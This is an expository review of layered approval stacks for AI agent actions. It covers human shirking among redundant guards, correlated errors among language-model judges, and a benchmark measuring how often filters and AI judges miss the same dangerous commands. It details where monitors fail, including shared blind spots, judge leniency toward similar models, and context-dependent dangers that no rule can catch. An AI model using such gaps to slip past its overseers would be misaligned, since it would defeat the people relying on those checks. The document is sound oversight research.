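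The order of the checks makes little difference in this theory, because the approver's effort matters only if the other layer misses a problem, whether that layer comes earlier or later. But the approver's effort does depend on what they can infer from the arrangement. If an AI judge escalates only suspicious actions, the approver can infer that a request is more likely to be dangerous and that nobody will check it afterward, so the theory predicts more effort than when the judge has already passed the action. This advantage shrinks if most escalations turn out to be false alarms, because the approver learns to expect little benefit from reading them.

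### How more guards could mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire and described three ways in which adding protection can reduce safety. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints much of his argument.

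An added backup can cause a common-mode failure, as when an extra aircraft engine explodes and brings down the plane. Similarly, an added guard may be working for the attackers. A compromised approval layer would usually do less damage than such a guard, because when each layer has a veto, the compromised layer can let an action through but cannot cancel another layer's veto.

People may also shirk when others share their task. Engineers developed the theory of redundancy for machine parts. Unlike those parts, guards know about each other, and they may relax because they expect their colleagues to make up for it. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, applies this to people who know that some colleagues have already checked a system and that others will check it later. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down,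 although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the reason. This is plausible, but the crash alone cannot show that fewer reviewers would have found the mistake.

Sagan's remaining concern is overcompensation, in which people respond to added protection by taking more risk. The main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in its booster rocket. Four senior managers at the rocket's manufacturer had supported postponing the launch but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that a second O-ring backed up the first. The cold had weakened both O-rings. Other accounts put more weight on pressure to launch, or on rules that had gradually led NASA to accept unusual risks.

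A company that adds an AI judge could overcompensate by giving its agent access to live customer databases. Suppose the judge cuts the miss rate from 10% to 5%, but the wider access raises the number of dangerous actions the agent proposes from 10 to 30 a month. On average, 1.5 dangerous actions a month now get through instead of one. The company is less safe despite the better approval stack, even if every approver works as hard as before.

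### How fast effectiveness falls

Sagan illustrated shirking with a small model, which *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) restates and criticises. In the model, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack. Each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points, and the attack succeeds only if every guard fails.

With two guards, each is 60% effective. Both fail 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so the pair succeeds 84% of the time. With three guards, each is 45% effective and the team succeeds 83% of the time. Beyond that, the drop in each guard's effectiveness outweighs the benefit of adding another guard. Four guards are barely better than one, five are much worse than one, and with six, each guard's effectiveness is zero.

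Bunn changed one assumption so that each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting 15 points. The difference grows as guards are added because a fixed subtraction takes a larger share of what remains. Fifteen points is a fifth of the first guard's 75% but half of the 30% that remains with four guards.

| Guards | No shirking | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
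|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | over 99% | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | over 99% | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | over 99% | 0% | 91% | 99% |

With the 0.85 multiplier, the team's effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. The team does worse than a single guard only when it has fourteen or more. With a multiplier of 0.95, effectiveness approaches 100% and stays there for any realistic number of guards.

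Bunn considered multiplication more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, which suggests that their managers have not seen effectiveness collapse after adding a few guards. This is a reasonable argument against a drop to zero, but it doesn't establish which multiplier is right, and Bunn acknowledged that no public data existed on the strength of the effect. Bunn also thought that each guard's effectiveness might at first rise as the force grew. Guards at some US nuclear plants had said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay.

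Approval stacks seldom include more than two or three people, so the choice between subtracting and multiplying matters less than the size of the first drop. Two guards who would each be 75% effective alone are better than one as long as each stays above 50%. For two approvers who would each catch 90% alone, the break-even point is about 68%. These figures assume that the two miss independently. If they tend to miss the same actions, a smaller drop is enough to cancel the benefit of the second person.

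Bunn proposed measuring the effect in the mock attacks that US nuclear facilities already staged, but noted that the guards knew when a test was under way. People who know they are being tested probably shirk less, so such tests could make the effect look smaller than it is.

### Shirking in a simulated guard force

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms over time. In the model, managers hire more guards whenever they perceive less security than they want. Their perception lags behind reality, so they can keep hiring after they have enough.

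The results supported two of the three hypotheses. Infiltrators among the guards, a common-mode failure, made security fall as the force grew. Shirking alone made the force inefficient but did not cause security to collapse. However, it worsened the infiltration problem because managers hired more people to make up for the lost effort. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators.

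The result for shirking depends heavily on how far guards' effectiveness is assumed to fall. In an earlier conference version of the model, a guard's effectiveness falls to 70% of its normal level when the force is 20% larger than necessary, and to a minimum of 55% when it is twice as large. The facility needs ten fully effective guards. If managers exceed that number, security drops, and on these figures it returns to the target only at about 17 guards. Ghaffarzadegan reports that other versions of the effect give the same overall pattern as long as effectiveness does not approach zero. Without that minimum, extra hiring might never restore security to the target. The simulation therefore shows what follows from each assumption about guards, not how much real guards reduce their effort.

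### Why saving effort can be reasonable

In the guard models, effort depends on the number of people, but Karau and Williams's account suggests that it should depend on how often the other layer misses. An illustration with invented figures shows how much this could matter, though real approvers may respond less strongly.

Suppose an approver's catch rate is 0.9 times the chance that the other layer missed. Alone, with no other layer to catch anything, the approver catches 90% and misses 10%. Assuming that the misses are otherwise independent, adding another layer has these effects:

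| Other layer's miss rate | Approver's catch rate | Joint miss rate | Joint miss rate if the approver still caught 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other layer | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 45% | 27.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 18% | 16.4% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% | 9.1% | 1% |

Here, adding a layer that catches half of all dangerous actions nearly triples the number that get through. The stack beats the approver alone only if the new layer misses fewer than about 11% of dangerous actions. Even then, the new layer provides almost all of the protection, because the approver has nearly stopped checking. If the approver reacts only half as strongly, catching 67.5% beside a layer that misses 50%, the joint miss rate is still 16%. A mediocre check can therefore do more harm than a good one, because the approver relaxes and the check doesn't catch enough to make up for it.

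Even a diligent approver may check less when an earlier layer stops most dangerous actions. Suppose 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous and a careful reading takes one minute per action, so reading everything takes about 167 hours. An approver who works alone and catches 90% finds nine dangerous actions, or one per 18.5 hours or so. If an earlier layer has already stopped nine of the ten, the same approver, reading just as carefully, finds 0.9 on average, or about one per 185 hours. An approver with other work to do could sensibly spend some of that time elsewhere. But the company may have added the earlier layer to reduce misses, and may still assume that the approver catches 90%.

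Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, turned this reasoning into a formal model. Several people independently check a system for errors, and each chooses how carefully to work. If all of them miss an error, the system crashes and each receives the same punishment. More careful checking lowers the chance of a crash but costs effort. With n checkers who each miss a share m of errors, each person's effort settles where

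p × mⁿ⁻¹ × B = −c′(m)

Here p is the chance that there is an error, B is the punishment, and −c′(m) is the extra effort needed to lower one's own miss rate slightly. The left side is the benefit of lowering it. This includes the other checkers' miss rates because one person's care changes the outcome only when everyone else misses the error.

In the model, each person always checks less carefully as others join. Whether the joint miss rate also rises depends on how quickly the effort required grows as a person's miss rate, m, falls. Suppose that halving m always takes the same additional effort, and that a lone checker would miss 10%. Two checkers would then each miss 32% and three would each miss 46%, so the joint miss rate stays at 10% however many people join. If effort instead grows in proportion to 1/m, so that very careful checking takes prohibitive effort, two checkers would reach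 a joint miss rate of 4.6%. This is better than 10% but far from the 1% they would achieve if each checked as carefully as they would alone. If effort grows more slowly than in the first case, adding a checker makes the joint miss rate worse.

In Cheng's model, every checker receives the full punishment after a crash, so having other checkers doesn't reduce anyone's punishment. Each person still checks less carefully because their effort is less likely to matter. They also ignore how their care benefits the others. In the example where the joint miss rate stays at 10%, two checkers who took each other's punishment into account would lower it to 5%.

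### When the theories predict more effort

A weak partner should make an approver work harder than a strong one would. In the illustration above, the approver catches 45% of dangerous actions when paired with a layer that misses half of them, but only 9% when paired with one that misses a tenth. Psychologists use the term "social compensation" for extra effort to make up for a poor partner. In both the illustration and Cheng's model, compensation reduces the loss of effort but doesn't raise effort above what the same person would make alone.

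Concern for fairness could instead lead people to check less. According to Latané and colleagues, people may reduce their effort if they think their partners are slacking, because they don't want to work for someone who isn't trying. An approver would probably compensate for a careless colleague if they cared mainly about protecting the database, but not if they cared mainly about fairness. This resentment seems less likely when the partner is an AI judge, since few people would think of an AI that judges poorly as lazy.

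To remedy this, Latané and colleagues favoured making each person's contribution identifiable. They expected people to work equally hard in groups of any size if others could measure and reward their individual work. To apply this to approvers, the company would have to find out what each person had missed, not just log their names. It could do so by inserting harmless test requests that look dangerous. It would also have to count a miss even if another layer would have caught it. If it investigated only the disasters that got past everyone, an approver would still gain little by checking closely when a reliable judge was also checking.

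A later check could even increase effort if the second reviewer acted as an audience. Latané and colleagues discuss the theory that people do better on simple, familiar tasks when someone is evaluating them. An approver might read more carefully if the second reviewer will see and grade the decision than if that reviewer will silently make a separate one. The benefit is less clear for a long, unfamiliar script, because the theory concerns tasks that people already do well.

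A company can also assign the approver a question that no other layer covers. An AI judge might check whether a command deletes data, while a person who knows the business checks whether anyone still needs that data. The approver then can't rely on the judge to catch a mistake about that need, and is clearly the one responsible for it. Making a check easier should help too, as Shepperd's account implies. If the request shows when the database last received an order, the approver can test the agent's claim in seconds instead of searching for the evidence.

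Finally, another layer may encourage someone who had considered the task hopeless. Bunn expected this effect on guards who would otherwise run away. A person facing thousands of requests a day may approve them all because reading a few seems pointless. If a filter leaves only twenty, the person can read each one carefully and may catch more than before, even knowing that the filter has already checked them.

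## Measurements of shared errors among AI models

Researchers have measured how often AI models make the same mistakes by giving many of them the same questions or programming tasks and counting the errors they share. The method comes from tests of human-written software that predate language models.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known of these tests in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. It checked fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of radar points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to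 enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

The programs were good; six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the calculation, estimates that if failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed on about 127 of the inputs. Two or more failed on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed together. The gap was about 100 times the standard deviation expected by chance, and 2.33 times would have been enough to reject independence at 99% confidence.

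Many of the shared failures came from subtle mistakes. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so a common teacher cannot explain them. Inputs that are hard for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, could explain much of the excess in shared failures, because the test assumed that a given program was equally likely to fail on any input.

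Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five coding agents running a total of 23 models, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On the million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, but two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times. If the failures had been independent, 115 such cases would be expected.

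Most of these failures had the same cause. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. This can give the wrong answer when the points form a long, flat triangle, because a much smaller circle can contain them. Changing the agent or the programming language often made no difference. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

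Ron and colleagues nonetheless conclude that combining programs is useful. Majority voting in every possible trio reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, more than half of the single programs' failures came from one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program. Voting did little to prevent the common mistakes, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

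*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of twelve models on 224 programming problems, a broader basis for general claims than a single specification. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, that share was below 30%. The choice of models affected the benefit much more than the programming language or the prompt did.

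### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions allow comparisons among far more models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models, mostly through two public leaderboards that list each model's answers. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

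On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance.

These baselines assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option seemed plausible, and people might choose it too. For a company that wants a second opinion, though, the reason matters less than the fact that both models are wrong.

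Kim and colleagues also estimated that, on the larger leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more, and on the smaller leaderboard accuracy mattered much more than company. Agreement there rose by about 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 2.2 points when they came from the same company. Two of the best models from rival companies may therefore share more of their errors than two mediocre models from one company.

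The 60% figure does not directly apply to approval layers. If judges can only allow or block an action, any two that miss a dangerous one give the same wrong answer, because both allowed it. The relevant measure for a stack is how often both judges are wrong about the same action, which depends partly on each judge's own error rate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that accounts for accuracy, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, and CAPA removes that part of the agreement:

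CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would choose the same option if each picked according to its own probabilities, averaged over all the questions. For each question, the two models' probabilities for the same option are multiplied, and the products are added up. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree, either because both are right or because both happen to choose the same wrong option.

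Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, and always put all their probability on one option. Unrelated models would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3), so they would agree 65.3% of the time by chance. If the two models agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more often than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree.

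Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because a better model gives more correct answers and also tends to resemble a good judge. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

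An AI judge may therefore be too lenient toward an agent built on a similar model, even if the two come from different companies. According to Kim and colleagues, this can happen because a judge that would give the same wrong answer as the agent marks that answer as correct.

Models may also share more errors as they improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity was higher in the more accurate bands. It rose only slightly on harder questions, so they doubt that question difficulty explains the trend, but they did not establish the cause.

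### How many votes nine judges are worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how such overlap affects a panel of nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven families. On three sets of language questions, Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common answer among 100 people. On a fourth set, RewardBench, the models judged which of two responses was better.

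Kohli expressed the overlap as an effective number of votes. Let r be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. Averaging n independent judges divides the random variation in their error rate by n. Correlation makes that variation larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, so n judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

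independent ones. On RewardBench, r was 0.44, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52, or about two votes. As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, which is about 2.3 here. A panel of a hundred such judges would be worth 2.24 votes, so the last 91 would together add about a quarter of a vote.

| Task | Average correlation | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
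|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same task with other sentences (SNLI) | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation fits better? (AlphaNLI) | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which response is better? (RewardBench) | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the three language tasks, the majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a majority vote of independent judges would have been. It beat the best single judge only on MNLI, by 0.2 points. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, while the expected rate for independent judges is about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, from 0.39 to 0.46.

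The prediction for independent judges already allowed for some items being harder than others. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and on MNLI this explained only about 7% of the gap, or 13.5% with a finer division. But this measure would miss any item that people find easy and every model finds hard. The results therefore show that difficulty for people does not fully explain the models' shared errors, which is compatible with Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

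Some of the "errors" on the language tasks may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity probably explains only a small part of the overlap, since the nine judges were worth just 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

### What correlation means for a stack of vetoes

The effective number of votes describes an average, and a stack of vetoes does not take an average. For two judges, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that matters:

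joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two judges' miss rates, and r is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the joint miss rate the multiplication rule predicts, and the second is what the correlation adds. If each judge misses 10% of dangerous actions and r is 0.44, the joint miss rate is 1% + 0.44 × 9%, or about 5%. The second judge then halves the number of misses, whereas an independent judge would cut it to a tenth. The earlier example of easy and hard actions, with a joint miss rate of 4.2%, corresponds to a correlation of 0.36, which is close to what researchers have since measured in real models.

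The newest judges share more of their errors than small models do. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared ten judges made from five small, openly available models with three leading models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The small judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. The leading models were right on 91–93% of RewardBench pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adjusting for how hard the small models found each item left the correlation among the leading models almost unchanged.

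Choosing judges by correlation alone would be a mistake. By the formula above, two judges that each err 8% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56, are both wrong on about 5% of items. Two small judges that each err 34% of the time, roughly the rate in this test, are both wrong on about 16% of items, even though their correlation is only 0.20.

### Whether another vendor's model helps

Using a second judge from a different company reduces overlap less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with one another.

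Gorbett and colleagues come closest to measuring a joint miss, because they counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. They compared 15 openly available models using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for about half of the joint errors, and the rest depends on how accurate each model is.

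Individual pairs varied far more than these averages did, with some jointly accepting 0.5% of false claims and others 29%. A company would learn more by testing the two judges it plans to use than by checking who made them.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. But the test misses cases where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, which may be the more dangerous errors.

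Mixing strong and weak models reduced the overlap more. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small models had a correlation of only 0.07 on RewardBench, and adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

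### Better ways to combine the verdicts

A panel that counts every vote equally may waste information. Kohli tried two standard remedies, one that infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes and one that weights the judges by their known accuracy. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Both methods account for each judge's accuracy but assume that the judges err independently, so they count a shared mistake several times.

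Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, had more success by estimating how the judges' votes depend on one another. Their method adapts a physics model of magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. It uses a few thousand or fewer unlabelled examples to estimate how strongly each pair of judges votes together, and can then give less weight to agreement between two judges that nearly always agree. A more flexible version lets this pattern differ between the two possible answers, so the way the judges agree also helps indicate which answer is correct.

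With six judges, the flexible version correctly decided whether a passage answered a question 90% of the time, compared with 82% for a weighted majority and 80% for a plain one. It correctly classified 79% of comments as toxic or non-toxic, against 72% and 69%, and was right on 68% of summaries, against 61% and 60%. These large gains show that Kohli's 11% is not a general limit on what better vote counting can achieve.

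It is less certain how well such methods carry over to new material. One correlation-based method that Kohli tried closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI. Hossain and colleagues built a system that picks a voting rule based on 100 examples with known answers. When they applied it to eight new datasets, it picked the plain majority vote every time.

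Counting methods help little when each approval layer has a veto. If all the layers miss an action they should have blocked, the vote to approve it is unanimous, and reweighting the votes doesn't change the result unless the rule can override unanimous approval.

With vetoes, however, a single judge who is right can block an action that the majority wrongly approves. In the study of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority of Kohli's panel was wrong on 28% of the MNLI items, but all nine judges were wrong on only 5%.

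This protection also produces many false alarms. The nine judges were all right on only 29% of the MNLI items. If their errors on harmless actions followed the same pattern, nine vetoes would stop 71% of those actions. The MNLI questions are probably harder than most approval decisions, so these figures only illustrate the tradeoff.

Correlations between pairs also underestimate how often all the checks in a longer stack fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.1% predicted from pairwise correlations. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise ratio, but the finding suggests that some problems cause every model to fail at once, like the common cause in the beta-factor model. A company that has tested its judges only in pairs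 could therefore underestimate how often all of them miss an error. Chen also found that among models of similar quality, a varied group did better than repeated runs of one model.

### How far test questions resemble agent actions

Nearly all of these measurements used questions or programming tasks with a known right answer. Approval decisions often depend on something less definite, such as whether "clean up unused resources" gave permission to delete a particular database. Results on law, mathematics and sentence meaning cannot show whether models would disagree more about such requests or would share a tendency to interpret permission too broadly.

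Most of the tests also counted every kind of error together. For a stack of vetoes, the correlation that matters is between misses on dangerous actions, and it could differ from the correlation between false alarms. Gorbett and colleagues measured the acceptance of false claims separately, but those claims were not written to deceive a judge, as an attacker's disguised command might be.

In other ways, the tests may exaggerate the overlap. All the models in a test normally receive the same text, while a company can give its layers different evidence, for example by showing the agent's tool outputs to one judge but not another. The panels also consisted entirely of language models, so the tests did not measure how a judge's misses overlap with those of a fixed rule.

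However, the models in most of these studies answered the same questions separately. An AI judge reviews another model's output, and Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be more correlated in that case.

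## A direct test of stacked gates on agent actions

In October 2026, Yang published a test that used proposed agent actions instead of exam questions. A rule filter and several AI judges checked the same actions, and Yang counted how often they missed the same dangerous ones. Two AI judges gave little more protection than one. A filter and a judge together gave about as much protection as the multiplication rule predicts, although the filter did far worse on kinds of action its rules did not cover.

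### The actions and the layers

The test had 1,119 actions, including shell commands, database queries and requests to cloud services. According to their labels, a safe system would block 560 of them, allow 379, and run the other 180 with a warning. Yang counted misses on the 560 and false alarms on the 379.

The actions came from three collections. The first 300 were written during the development of AgentTrust, Yang's open-source tool for checking agent actions. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), the May paper that introduced the tool, explains that many of the dangerous actions closely resemble harmless ones. For example, deleting a project's downloaded code libraries is harmless, but almost the same command can erase a whole disk. The next 630 covered a wider range of developer work. The last 189 covered areas that the filter's rules did not target, such as cloud accounts and software packages.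 An independent person labelled these without seeing the original labels, and Yang kept only the actions on which the two labels agreed, so they are probably clearer than many real cases.

The filter has 174 rules, each of which checks the action's text for a pattern. It had an advantage on the first two collections because the project tuned the rules on the 300 actions and added more when the 630 exposed a gap.

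The four judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Claude models. Each layer could allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it, or send it to a person for review. A dangerous action that runs with a warning still runs, so Yang counted warnings as misses. Reviews are harder to classify, so Yang reported every result twice. The strict count treats a review as a miss because nothing has yet stopped the action, and the lenient count treats it as a catch. Individually, the layers missed these shares of the 560 dangerous actions:

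| Layer | Lenient count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Rule filter | 13.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.0% | 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 (partly Opus 4.8) | 10.5% | 10.9% |

Yang showed the judges each action's type, tool, content and settings, but hid its written description because it often revealed the answer. When Yang showed the descriptions to another judge, a DeepSeek model, its strict misses on the 189-action collection fell from seven to none.

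The judges did not see the user's request either, so the test measures whether a layer recognises a dangerous command, but not whether it can tell what the user permitted. Mistakes about permission caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its own judge.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang's main measure converts a stack's joint miss rate into a number of independent layers. It asks how many independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, would let through the same share of dangerous actions:

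equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product.

Under the lenient count, Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%, so g is also 10.5%. If their misses were independent, about six actions (1.1%) would have gotten past both judges, but 29 (5.2%) did. The formula gives ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.32, so the two judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers. The result would be one if they had missed exactly the same actions and two if their misses had been independent.

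The filter missed 13.4% and Opus missed 10.5%, so g is 11.9%. If the layers were independent, about eight actions would have gotten past both, but seven did, or 1.25%. Dividing ln(0.0125) by ln(0.119) gives −4.38 / −2.13, or 2.06. Because this is slightly above 2, the layers' misses overlapped a little less than they would by chance.

The measure can mislead when one layer is much weaker than the other. Suppose a judge misses 10% of dangerous actions, and a filter misses 50%, including all those the judge misses. The filter adds nothing, yet the formula gives 1.54 layers. Yang therefore reports each stack's floor, the value it would have if the best layer's misses all got past the other layers too. For pairs in the combined data, the floor was never above 1.17 under the strict count, so this problem hardly affects the main comparison. It matters much more on the 189-action collection, where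 the filter was weak.

The measure also differs from the effective votes Kohli calculated for judge panels because it describes how often every layer misses the same action.

### Adding a judge or adding a filter

Under the strict count, every pair of judges was equivalent to between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, and the filter with one judge was equivalent to between 1.86 and 2.09. The table shows how many of the 560 dangerous actions got past each stack, along with the number expected from multiplying the layers' miss rates.

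| Stack | Expected if independent | Actual joint misses | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 12 | 53 | 1.22 |
| Haiku and Opus | 8 | 35 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 11 | 32 | 1.44 |
| All three Claude judges | 2 | 32 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 0.2 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Filter and Haiku | 11 | 14 | 1.86 |
| Filter and GPT-5.5 | 8 | 10 | 1.88 |
| Filter and Sonnet | 15 | 14 | 2.03 |
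| Filter and Opus | 8 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Filter and all four judges | 0.02 | 2 | 2.77 |

The filter paired with any one judge let through fewer dangerous actions than all four judges together. Under the lenient count, however, the four judges missed only five, and three of the four filter-and-judge pairs missed more. The 2.77 figure for the full stack is also uncertain because it depends on only two joint misses.

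The median correlation between two judges' misses was 0.43, compared with 0.01 between the filter's misses and a judge's. All six correlations between judges were statistically significant, but none of the four involving the filter was.

Using judges from different companies helped little. GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude judge was worth 1.34 to 1.44 layers, slightly more than the 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude judges. But Yang collected GPT-5.5's verdicts separately, in larger batches and without recording the exact model version, so the procedure may explain the difference. Yang kept full records for the DeepSeek judge. Pairing it with any of the other four judges was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, while pairing it with the filter was worth 1.83. Hossain and colleagues similarly found that leading models from different companies share many errors on ordinary benchmarks.

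A filter and a language model fail for different reasons. A follow-up report also called *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) separates dangers that are visible in fixed text from dangers that depend on purpose or context. A command that makes private files public usually contains a recognizable setting, which a rule can match. A command that reads a stored password can be identical whether an engineer is fixing a fault or an intruder is stealing the password, so no text pattern can block one and allow the other. An AI judge cannot tell them apart either without information about why the agent is reading the password or where the password will go next.

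The difference between pairs of judges and filter-and-judge pairs is fairly clear in the combined data. When Yang repeatedly resampled the actions, the ranges for the two did not overlap under the strict count. A more cautious method produced overlap in 2 of 24 comparisons. But within each collection, the ranges overlapped in nearly every comparison, so the evidence depends on combining collections that all came from Yang's own project.

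### What each addition catches

Yang formed every possible stack of three from the four judges and counted how many of each stack's misses the remaining judge would catch and how many the filter would catch. Under the strict count, the four stacks had 98 misses in total, with some actions counted more than once because they got past several stacks. The remaining judge caught 22 of the 98, and the filter caught 86.

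The stack of three Claude judges let through 32 dangerous actions. GPT-5.5 caught 13 of those, and the filter caught 28.

Under the lenient count, the filter's advantage shrinks to 31 catches against 21, and most of that advantage comes from the stack without GPT-5.5. The other three stacks missed only five actions each, because GPT-5.5 had sent many dangerous actions to review.

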